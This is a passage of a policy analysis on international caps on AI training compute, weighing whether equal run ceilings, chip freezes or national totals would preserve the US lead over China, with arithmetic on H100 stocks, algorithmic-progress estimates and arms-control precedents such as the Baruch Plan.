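Its core is a very low ceiling that applies equally to all members, who would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that. In the example, a run at the ceiling needs only about 325 H100s for 90 days. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, and calculate that 100 H100s would reach the ceiling in 117 days and 10,000 in just over one day. Under this ceiling, dozens of countries could train a model as large as any the United States would be allowed to train.

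Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are below the ceiling but monitored. Anyone planning one must first submit the code and data, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week, need no approval.

The approval rule would let China limit how far the United States could turn its extra chips into extra models. On chips alone, the United States could do about 44,000 runs at the ceiling at once and China about 6,000, but each country's inspectors could refuse any of the other's runs.

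Under the draft, companies keep their chips, with no cap on holdings, and can go on running existing models for customers. Within 120 days, each member must register every group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site, where inspectors monitor how the owners use it.

Chip production also continues, except at factories that inspectors cannot monitor. However, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, may limit annual production to what is needed for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion". Using this power fully would come close to freezing chip holdings, but the council acts only by consensus, so China could veto such a limit.

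In this report's terms, the MIRI agreement sets an equal run ceiling with an optional freeze, and it has no national total or proportional limit. Based on those provisions alone, the second premise does not hold for the agreement.

The rules on technology are less even. Members would ban research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. Read literally, this would stop Huawei from catching up with Nvidia and SMIC from catching up with TSMC, as well as stopping the leaders from advancing further. The council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment between members, so the United States could veto sales of lithography machines to China instead of using export controls. Sales of finished chips between members would normally be allowed, though the draft doesn't oblige the United States to license them. These rules would do more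 than the ceiling to preserve the American lead in hardware.

The draft would also let owners keep running existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP, but nobody could train a new one. By the draft's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models by the middle of 2025. A country that had the best models when the agreement was signed would therefore keep them, and its rivals could not catch up by training larger ones. The research ban would also largely prevent rivals from catching up through better methods.

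A ceiling below the size of existing models can preserve a lead in models, rather than in chips, even though it is the same for everyone. This doesn't make the agreement bad for China, since the gap in models might have grown without a limit, and anyone can download many of the large models. But it gives the trailing state good reason to ask for a ceiling at least as high as its rival's largest existing model. A ceiling that high would be fairer but less safe. Scher and colleagues want a low one because they think larger models are dangerous and because better methods keep making models of a given size more capable.

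Scher and colleagues list as a drawback of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This seems right for future training, where the United States would lose the most. American companies have most of the chips, would have done most of the large training runs, and have spent the most money expecting to do them. China would give up fewer runs and gain an equal vote over what everyone else may train.

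Many other countries have enough chips to exceed the ceiling, so they would give up some training too. They would give up far less than the United States, because together they have only about 18 percent of the world's AI computing. Their bigger loss would be influence, because the United States and China could amend the agreement without them. A member that left would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and a state that never joined could not normally buy chips from members. The agreement would preserve the lead of both the United States and China over countries such as India and France.

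### The Compute Pause Button

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a set of tools rather than a treaty text like the MIRI draft. Their "Compute Pause Button" combines controls on chips, chipmakers and buyers that would let governments stop large training runs. They suggest a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, which experts would revise as training methods improve. This is an equal run ceiling, but several of the tools for enforcing it would themselves work as other kinds of limit.

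One tool is a licence that gives each chip a budget of FLOP. Once the budget is used, the chip stops or slows down until an authority renews the licence. Giving equal chips equal budgets may be fair for companies, but for states it amounts to a proportional limit. If each H100-equivalent gets 10^21 FLOP every 90 days, the United States can perform 1.44 × 10^28 FLOP in that period and China 2 × 10^27, the same 7.2 to 1 ratio as their chip stocks. The same technology could enforce an equal national total if the authority gave each country the same budget to divide among its chips.

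Another kind of limit caps how many chips can work together. A cap of 32,500 H100s per cluster would remove the American speed advantage, since a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 90 days in either country. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that the cap would work for long. They cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained large models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips and got results that were about as good.

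The paper also proposes quotas on chip production and on purchases by foreign buyers. Production quotas control the flow of new chips, so over time each country's stock would reflect its share of the quota. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of who would hand out the quotas. They suggest that a council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could decide which foreign buyers may have chips, and how many. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so under either of those bodies its rivals would set its allowance. A Chinese negotiator could fairly say that this preserves the American lead. During a production halt, though, there would be few chips for such quotas to divide, apart from those China makes itself.

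### Raising the ceiling or ending it

Most people who propose a training limit expect it to end eventually, and Finke (2026) considers how it might end in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that China and the members of NATO agree on a single ceiling on the compute used in a training run, at a time when American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. He doesn't assume a ban on research, so models keep improving under the ceiling as developers find better methods and data.

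In another of Finke's scenarios, a country outside the agreement that was far behind gets enough chips for a single run at the limit. He says this would put it on "roughly equal footing" with the leading members. If he is right, the second premise is false, and chips beyond those needed for one run hardly matter. But the example suggests that he overstates how much a ceiling would equalize countries. A country with 32,500 H100s could match the largest American model under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, but the United States could do 440 such runs for every one that country did. If progress depends on better methods, the country that can run more experiments should find them sooner.

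He recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out what must be true before developers may safely train larger models. If the members could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. Otherwise they would raise the ceiling in steps. Each step would give back some of the advantage that the ceiling had taken from the leading state:

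| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | American runs at once | Chinese runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 44,000 | 6,200 |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 440 | 60 |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 44 | 6 |
| 10^28 | 3.25 million | 4 | 0 |

The ratio of the two stocks is the same in every row. But with a ceiling of 10^28 FLOP, China could no longer complete a run at the ceiling in 90 days. It would need all its chips for about 146 days, while the United States could complete four such runs in 90. In this example, once the ceiling rises above about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, the most China could put into one run in 90 days, the United States could do larger runs than China in that time. So the state that is behind has an interest in when and how far the ceiling rises, and should want each increase to depend partly on whether it can reach the new level.

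The same goes for the end of the agreement. A ceiling stops the leading state from using its larger stock of chips to train bigger models, but the state still has the chips. If the limit lapsed after five years and American companies had been buying chips for the last two or three, the United States could start larger runs at once, with a bigger lead in holdings than when it signed. An equal national total has the same weakness. Under a freeze of holdings, the United States would at least have to buy more chips first.

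Finke would also let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months, so members who saw an outsider begin to build one could leave in time to stay ahead. During a production halt, an outsider would have to obtain existing chips, which might take longer. A longer notice period would be safer for the states behind, because four months is enough for the United States to prepare a much larger run than China can.

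### An equal ceiling with a ban on new chips

Someone who accepts all this arithmetic could still defend the objection by arguing that states would not adopt an equal run ceiling by itself, even if such a ceiling does not depend on holdings. States would worry that a rival was stockpiling chips to use when it broke the agreement, and inspectors would struggle to track millions of new chips. Since production would already have stopped, the simplest solution would be to keep it stopped. The agreement would then combine an equal run ceiling with a ban on new chips, which would freeze holdings.

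The MIRI draft offers some support for this. Scher and colleagues say that if inspectors could not monitor factories or prevent smuggling, members could ban the production of AI chips. They prefer to let production continue, because the chips have many safe uses and they think monitoring is feasible. They treat the ban as a fallback, and a ceiling doesn't require it. But a halt would make a ban more tempting to Washington, because at first the ban would mainly close Chinese factories.

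Suppose that in the example the halt lasts three years, both countries lose 8 percent of their chips a year, and China could add a fifth of its original stock each year, the higher of the two outputs considered earlier. Without a ban, the United States would end up able to do about 345 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once and China about 82. With a ban, China could do only 48. The ban would therefore reduce China's training capacity by about two fifths, but it would not change the size of the largest model either country could train.

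The reply is therefore half right. A ban does bring unequal holdings back into the agreement, and it favours the United States during the halt. But the ceiling still prevents the state with larger holdings from using them to train larger models, so the package preserves less of the lead than a freeze alone would. That state could still do more training runs, so it matters how much this remaining advantage is worth.

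Once foreign factories recover, the ban would mainly hold back American companies. China could offer to accept the ceiling immediately but the ban only from the day TSMC resumed production. It would then keep the chips it had made during the halt, and the ban would prevent the American purchases that would otherwise follow. The United States would want a ban that started immediately and ended when TSMC resumed production.

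## What extra accelerators are worth when training is limited

The objection's third premise is that unequal chip holdings still confer power while a training limit is in force. An equal run ceiling is the hardest test of this premise, because it prevents every state from using extra chips to train a larger model. Extra chips are still worth a lot under such a ceiling, so the premise holds for nearly any limit. Their value comes mostly from letting a state run more copies of a model. They do much less to help it build a better model than its rival's.

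### How developers divide their computing now

Training the models that a company releases takes a small part of its computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final training runs. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went to experiments, generating text for training data, and training models that were never released. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

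Inference takes much of the remaining computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final training runs were still about a tenth of R&D computing, they took around 5 percent of the company's total.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier. At least 66 percent went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

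Much of the world's AI computing happens outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The other chips run smaller developers' models, generate images and video, support work in biology and robotics, and recommend online content. In mid-2025, about half of Meta's chips were used to rank posts and advertisements.

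If the other four laboratories resembled OpenAI, the final training runs of all five used perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the world's AI computing. A ceiling on the size of training runs would therefore leave nearly all of the leading state's chips free for the work they already do. It would still disrupt the laboratories, because many of their experiments prepare for larger runs and would lose their purpose.

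### More copies and longer reasoning

The number of copies of a model that a state can run is proportional to its stock of chips. In the earlier example, the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, so the United States could run 7.2 times as many copies of the same model.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the capacity to run more AI systems matters more than having the best model. It treats AI systems as "virtual employees" and puts the American advantage over China in computing power at roughly tenfold, so the United States could employ about ten times as many in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. The extra output would help pay for further investment, which would increase the advantage.

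Ten times as many AI copies might not produce ten times the output, because companies would presumably give the first copies the most valuable work. But for now, demand is far from satisfied. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. If chip production halted, the supply of chips could not grow, so each chip would probably become more valuable.

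China may get more out of each copy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post based partly on private conversations, Beijing accepts models one or two years behind and hopes to win by putting them into factories, robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. If that works, the American advantage in AI's economic and military effects would be smaller than the 7.2 to 1 advantage in copies.

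A state can also use its extra chips to improve each copy's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers can improve a model's outputs by using more computing when it runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer. A model can also make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one, which works well for computer code and mathematical proofs because a program can check them. But if the state uses 7.2 times as much computing as China on every question, it can answer only as many questions as China can.

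Some military and intelligence work depends heavily on quantity. An agency with seven times as many copies could read more intercepted messages or search more software for flaws. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that a small advantage can bring a disproportionate reward when one side gains only by beating the other. Its examples are financial trading and lawsuits, but the same is probably true of cyber operations.

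They also suggest that whoever has the most computing power could defend itself by running more or faster copies of its models, even if its rivals' models were as good. This may not work in biotechnology, where a fairly weak model might design a toxin that a stronger one could not find a cure for. So a large stock of chips probably helps more with surveillance and software than with biological threats, and it may matter little for weapons that run their models on an onboard chip.

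### Using surplus chips to improve a model

Extra chips can also improve the next model, even if the final run can be no larger than a rival's, for example by allowing more small experiments to find better training methods. The number of experiments grows with the stock of chips, but discoveries probably grow more slowly, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work and have to wait for one result before planning the next test. Nobody has established the true relationship, but as an illustration, if the pace of discovery rose with the square root of experimental computing, 7.2 times the computing would make discovery 2.7 times as fast.

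A ceiling would slow this research further if the best ideas need large tests. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and ran some small tests of its own. It found that developers had needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate the most important advances, and could not simply scale them up from small versions. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would leave room for fairly large tests, while one of 10^24 would leave much less.

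Surplus chips can produce training data too. A laboratory can have an existing model write thousands of solutions to a problem, discard the wrong ones and train a new model on the rest. Writing the solutions is inference, so it wouldn't count towards a run ceiling unless the agreement said so. The data could be valuable, since Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Returns would presumably diminish here as well, because a model learns less from the hundredth solution to a problem than from the first.

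OpenAI has already improved a model without a larger final run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more computing in total to develop it, counting experiments. The company's yearly spending on computing for R&D rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion over the period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single capability score, on which GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The 0.56 difference is about as much as the best models normally gain in a year.

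Automated AI research could make the advantage grow faster than the stock of chips. A state with more chips could run more automated researchers, and if they found better methods, each chip could do more work, including more research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as making this loop its core business plan. But automated researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. If important ideas have to be tested at scale, a ceiling on the size of training runs would hold back automated researchers as well as human ones. This use of surplus chips could support the objection more than any other, and its effect is also the hardest to predict.

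### Why models keep improving under a ceiling

A ceiling limits how many operations go into a run, but developers can achieve more with those operations as methods improve. If reaching a given capability takes a sixth as much computing each year as it did the year before, then after one year a run at the ceiling would match a run 6 times as large using today's methods. After two years it would match one 36 times as large, and after three years, 216 times. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then match one of 2.16 × 10^28 FLOP today. That is about half of what all the American chips in the example could do in 90 days, and 3.5 times what all the Chinese chips could.

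The sixfold figure comes from Ho and colleagues. They model capability as

C = k × log F + b

where F is the training computing in FLOP and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They then measured how fast b rose among the best models, which was 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

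On these figures, capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year under a fixed ceiling. The best models have been gaining 0.55 points a year as training runs have grown, so a ceiling would leave a little over half the present rate of progress. Three years at that rate would add 0.9 points, compared with the 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The estimate is shaky because k is estimated from only three families of models. Depending on the family and on statistical error, the yearly gain could be anything from nothing to fiftyfold.

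Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares its result with that of a 2024 paper by Ho and others. The earlier paper covers an earlier period and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Gain after three years |
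|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | Pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 27 |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | The most capable models, across many tests | 6 | 216 |
| Ho and colleagues, second measure | The models with the most efficient methods | 9 | 729 |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing level, 2023 to 2025, including later training stages | 16 to 60 | 4,096 to 216,000 |

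The figure of 3 is probably too low here because it leaves out the later training stages, which have recently mattered a lot. MIRI's figure is probably too high. It measures how little compute developers need to match a capability that someone else has already shown to be possible, which is easier than reaching a new one. Recent models also reason for longer when people use them, which moves some of the compute from training to inference, and their developers may have tuned them to the tests.

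A ceiling might also slow algorithmic gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithms improved roughly 3,360-fold over about a decade for models of recent size, or 2.3-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, the improvement may have been only 20-fold. Some better methods evidently help only in large runs. If past gains came partly from runs growing larger, states should expect slower gains once runs stop growing. But even a threefold yearly gain would make a fixed ceiling much looser by the end of a three-year agreement than at the beginning.

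### Who gains from better methods

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that everyone gets more from the same budget, so the biggest spenders reach new levels first and stay ahead even as capabilities spread.

Performance can be written as p = f(b), where b is the computing budget and f represents current methods. A ceiling B on the size of a training run changes this to p = f(min(b, B)). If B is 10^26 FLOP, the United States and China both have enough compute for a run of that size, so both get f(B), which rises as methods improve. Neither can use a larger budget to reach a new level of performance before the other.

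Ho and colleagues' formula roughly estimates how much the leader loses. A run 7.2 times as large adds 0.168 × log 7.2, or 0.33 points, about seven months of progress at the recent rate (five to nine, using the lowest and highest values of k). For a tenfold advantage, the formula gives a lead of a little over eight months, while Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years. A ceiling would remove this advantage from all new models.

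It would do less for states that lack the chips for a run at the ceiling. A state with 3,250 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a tenth of the ceiling. If training efficiency rose sixfold a year, the state would need about 15 months to match what a run at the ceiling achieves today. By then, a run at the ceiling would achieve what ten times as much compute achieves today. The access effect therefore continues below the ceiling, but it doesn't close the gap.

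All this assumes that everyone has the same methods. Pilz and colleagues start from that assumption and then drop it, because the largest developers attract the best researchers and keep more of their findings secret. In 2019 OpenAI explained in detail how it built GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

If American methods were six months ahead of Chinese ones, an American run at the ceiling would be worth about 2.4 times as much as a Chinese one, an advantage of 0.15 points. Extra chips would matter because they can be used to run the experiments that find new methods. The leading state could keep a better model under an equal ceiling, but only while it discovered new methods at least as fast as others learned of them.

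### How quickly others catch up

Chinese developers are months behind American ones, although China has perhaps a tenth of the computing. RAND explains this by comparing chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but not many products or large quantities. RAND notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their computing to train their best models.

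Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from four to seven months. In June, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. Many of the leading open models are Chinese. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and reported that the gap could grow to nine. GLM's developer, Zhipu, had reportedly delayed releases after losing access to rented chips. If so, computing power still limits how quickly Chinese companies can produce new models.

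Bloomberg Intelligence reached a different conclusion in October. It found the top Chinese model 3 percent behind the best American one on the LiveBench test, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a gap of a few points on one test is hard to convert into months, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China is "always months behind" on benchmarks of general capability, which fits most of the evidence.

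A lag of six and a half months equals about 0.3 points on Ho and colleagues' scale, close to the 0.33 that a 7.2-fold difference in computing would produce by itself. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that Chinese methods are nearly as good as American ones and that an equal training limit would remove most of the American lead in new models.

The lag may make Chinese methods look better than they are, because some of China's progress may come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they depend on distillation. American companies are making distillation harder by detecting such campaigns and hiding their models' reasoning from users. If they succeed, the lag could grow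 even under a ceiling.

Published papers, employees who change jobs, and theft also spread methods. Secrecy has reduced publishing, but it has to work against the other two as well. The leader's discoveries would therefore probably keep reaching China within months, at a much lower cost than making them. But a downloaded or copied model doesn't come with chips to run it on, so the United States would still be able to run more copies.

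### What it would cost to close the other uses

Advocates of a more equal agreement could reply that it should restrict research and inference as well as training. MIRI's draft, for instance, would ban research into better training methods. An effective ban would keep models from improving under a fixed training ceiling and stop the leading state from using surplus chips to find better methods.

A ban on research experiments would also be expensive. Training, research and internal use take at least two thirds of Anthropic's computing, and final training runs are probably a small part of that. Safety research uses many of the same techniques as the research being banned, so inspectors would have to decide which experiments to allow. Small experiments would be hard to detect. A ban would also preserve any existing lead in secret methods.

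A limit on inference would be even more expensive, because AI companies earn their money from inference. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion on the computing to serve them. If a limit halved that service and revenue fell by the same share, the company would lose about $8 billion in revenue over six months. It would save little on computing, because it has signed roughly $800 billion in computing contracts, and several of the largest require payment whether or not it uses the chips. Its customers would also lose at least $8 billion, assuming the service is worth more to them than they pay.

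How much a country would give up under a national limit depends on how low the limit is. If each country were held to the same total for all uses, equal to what 2 million H100-equivalents can do, 86 percent of the American chips in the example would sit idle. Chips that rank posts or serve scientists would have to stop too, unless inspectors could tell one kind of work from another. China might also object to a low limit if it does plan to win by using AI more widely.

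Narrower rules would be less disruptive, because companies could go on serving their customers. Negotiators could count the computing that produces a model's training data towards that model's ceiling, which would close one of the main ways around it. They could also limit the number of AI agents that do AI research. Inspectors would need to trace where training data came from to enforce the first rule, and to know what the agents were working on to enforce the second. Under both rules, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies as China.

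## Why a state that is behind might refuse or accept

A state accepts a limit if it expects to be at least as well off under it as without one (the participation condition). China has fewer chips whether or not it signs, so it should compare the limit with what it expects to happen without one. The objection's last premise, that China and other states behind would refuse to sign a limit that left them with fewer chips, omits this comparison.

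A state can accept a treaty that formally leaves it inferior for as long as it thinks the alternative is worse. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than America's in the 1922 naval treaty. Many of its naval officers wanted seven-tenths of the American total, but the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, settled for six-tenths because he thought Japan would fall further behind in an unrestricted race against American industry. In 1934, under leaders who judged its prospects differently, Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

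To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose that unrestricted training carries a 10 percent risk of an AI accident in which each country would lose 200 points, where points stand for everything a government cares about. A limit that cuts the risk to 2 percent is worth 0.08 × 200 = 16 points to each, before subtracting what each loses from the limit itself. A freeze of holdings at the start of a war over Taiwan would close China's chip factories but deprive the United States of few new chips, so suppose that China loses 10 points and the United States 4. The United States would lose more under an equal national total, so suppose that it loses 10 points there and China 4.

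| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of lower accident risk | 16 | 16 |
| Cost of a freeze of holdings | 10 | 4 |
| Net gain from the freeze | 6 | 12 |
| Cost of an equal national total | 4 | 10 |
| Net gain from the equal total | 12 | 6 |

Both countries gain from both agreements, so China would sign even the freeze if this were the only condition. This result depends heavily on what governments believe about accidents. If the limit cut the risk only from 4 to 2 percent, it would be worth 4 points to each country, and China would lose 6 points from the freeze.

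### When a rival gains more

Some theorists of international relations think that the participation condition is too generous. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state may reject a deal that benefits it if the deal benefits a rival more, because today's partner could be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it minds the gap. Under the freeze, China gains 6 and the United States 12, so China's utility is 6 − 6k. If k is 0.5, the result is 3 and China signs. If k is 1.5, the result is −3 and China refuses a deal that would have made it better off. Rearranging the formula, the state that gains less accepts only if V/W is at least k/(1 + k). With k at 1 it must gain at least half as much as its rival, and with k at 3 at least three quarters.

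This supports the premise less than it might seem to, because the theory predicts that any refusal will come from the state that gains less, which need not be the state that is behind. Under the equal national total, the United States gains 6 and its rival gains 12, so a k of 1.5 would make the United States refuse.

Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), explained k with a model in which states care about gaps only when a rival can use its extra gains against them. If the 6-point gap let the United States extract 9 points from China later by threatening force, China would end up with 6 − 9 = −3, the same as with a k of 1.5. If war were too costly for the threat to be credible, China would lose nothing later and should sign. Nuclear weapons make war between the two countries very costly, which should reduce their concern about gaps. But a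 state can use extra chips for espionage and cyber operations without starting a war, so the concern probably wouldn't disappear.

Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) adds that the problem is worst between two states and shrinks quickly as more states matter. Suppose China cares equally about its position against the United States and against everyone else, and the others gain nothing because they give up training without a say in the rules. China then falls 6 points behind the United States but moves 6 points ahead of the rest, so on average it loses no ground. AI is fairly close to Snidal's two-state worst case, since the United States and China have most of the world's chips and mainly watch each other.

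### Trust and inspection

A state that accepts a weaker position also has to worry about how the stronger side will use its strength. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) calls this a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a deal today, but if the deal makes one of them stronger, nothing stops that state from demanding better terms later. Its promise not to do so isn't credible, so the other state may prefer to fight or keep arming now.

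Suppose China signs the freeze and gains its 6 points. Three years later, the United States could break the agreement and force concessions on China worth 30 points. If China had kept adding chips, it could have held the concessions to 10 points. Signing could therefore lose China an extra 20 points, so it should sign only if it thinks the chance of that loss is below 30 percent (6 divided by 20). An American president could promise not to break the agreement, but could not bind a successor to that promise.

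In Powell's later *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the problem arises from large, rapid shifts in power rather than constant inequality. The timing of a limit therefore matters. A freeze on the first day of a Taiwan war would deny China the chance to narrow the gap while its own chip factories kept running, so China would have good reason to fear what came next. In an ordinary year, with American compute growing faster than China's, the same freeze would protect China from a shift against it. The main commitment problem would then be whether the United States would stay in the agreement.

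Inspections can help with broken promises, but they can also make a state less secure. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it exposes either side to attack. Often no level of monitoring does both. Suppose a state gains 10 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 10 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors must then catch more than half of all cheating to deter it. If inspections that thorough also reveal enough about a state's data centres to reduce its security by 8 points, a state that gains 6 from the agreement will refuse. It would sign if inspectors could learn the same thing about compliance while reducing its security by only 3.

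Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The cases can't show that the trade-off explains every failure, but they are too important to dismiss as exceptions.

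Transparency would probably harm China more than the United States. Perhaps a third of China's AI computing comes from smuggled chips, and an honest declaration would help American investigators work out how they arrived. China also has fewer large clusters, so losing one to sabotage would hurt it more. A production halt would make monitoring easier, because inspectors would have few new chips to track. But if a war between the two countries caused the halt, both would be reluctant to show each other where their data centres were.

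### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for a leading state proposing limits while its rivals were behind is from 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed in March that an international authority own or control uranium mines and every plant able to make bomb material. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented an amended version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added punishments for violators and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto them.

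The order of the steps favoured the United States. Controls would come first, including inspections and a survey of raw materials inside the Soviet Union. The United States would wait until the system worked before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had (about nine that summer) and handed over the rest of its knowledge. Acheson's committee reassured Americans that they would still be ahead if the plan broke down during the transition.

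Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, then destroy every bomb within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would pass its own laws against violations, and the permanent members of the Security Council would keep their veto. In 1947 the Soviet Union accepted periodic international inspections but still rejected international ownership and the loss of its veto.

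Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb programme while the United States kept a working arsenal. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed that arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Even if both had kept their promises, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not yet have made one.

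The commission approved Baruch's approach in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The approach could not work without Soviet consent, which the Soviet Union never gave. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether any plan could have succeeded. Barton Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) concludes that neither country was willing to take the risks the other required. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway describes Stalin as already determined after Hiroshima to have his own bomb, which suggests that a better American offer would have had little chance of success. Others put more weight on Baruch's amendments. Acheson later wrote that the language on punishment was almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse.

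If Holloway is right, the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan more because of what it expected to achieve without an agreement than because of the plan's terms. Stalin's spies had given him detailed American bomb designs, and he could expect to end the American nuclear monopoly within years. China would be in a similar position if it expected Huawei to catch up quickly. The Baruch Plan was harsher in one respect, though, because it asked the Soviet Union to forgo a capability it had never had, while an equal cap on the size of training runs would let China keep training models as large as any American one.

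### What the governments said in 2026

China and the United States agreed in May to hold a formal dialogue on AI. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes a shared worry that terrorists and criminals would misuse the technology. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, doubted that the two would be talking if China were ahead. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and spread them worldwide. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July, Chinese commentators were saying Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead.

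The closest thing to a test of China's attitude to a slowdown came in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for developers to slow down, with China's cooperation, and for the United States to keep denying China advanced chips. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It argued that others could use restrictions on AI to limit China's technological progress, according to NDTV Profit's summary in *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

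The reply in China's state media makes roughly the same claim as the objection's last premise. But Amodei had proposed his slowdown together with export controls, so the reply doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an equal ceiling without them. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described China's difficulty by asking what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to computing.

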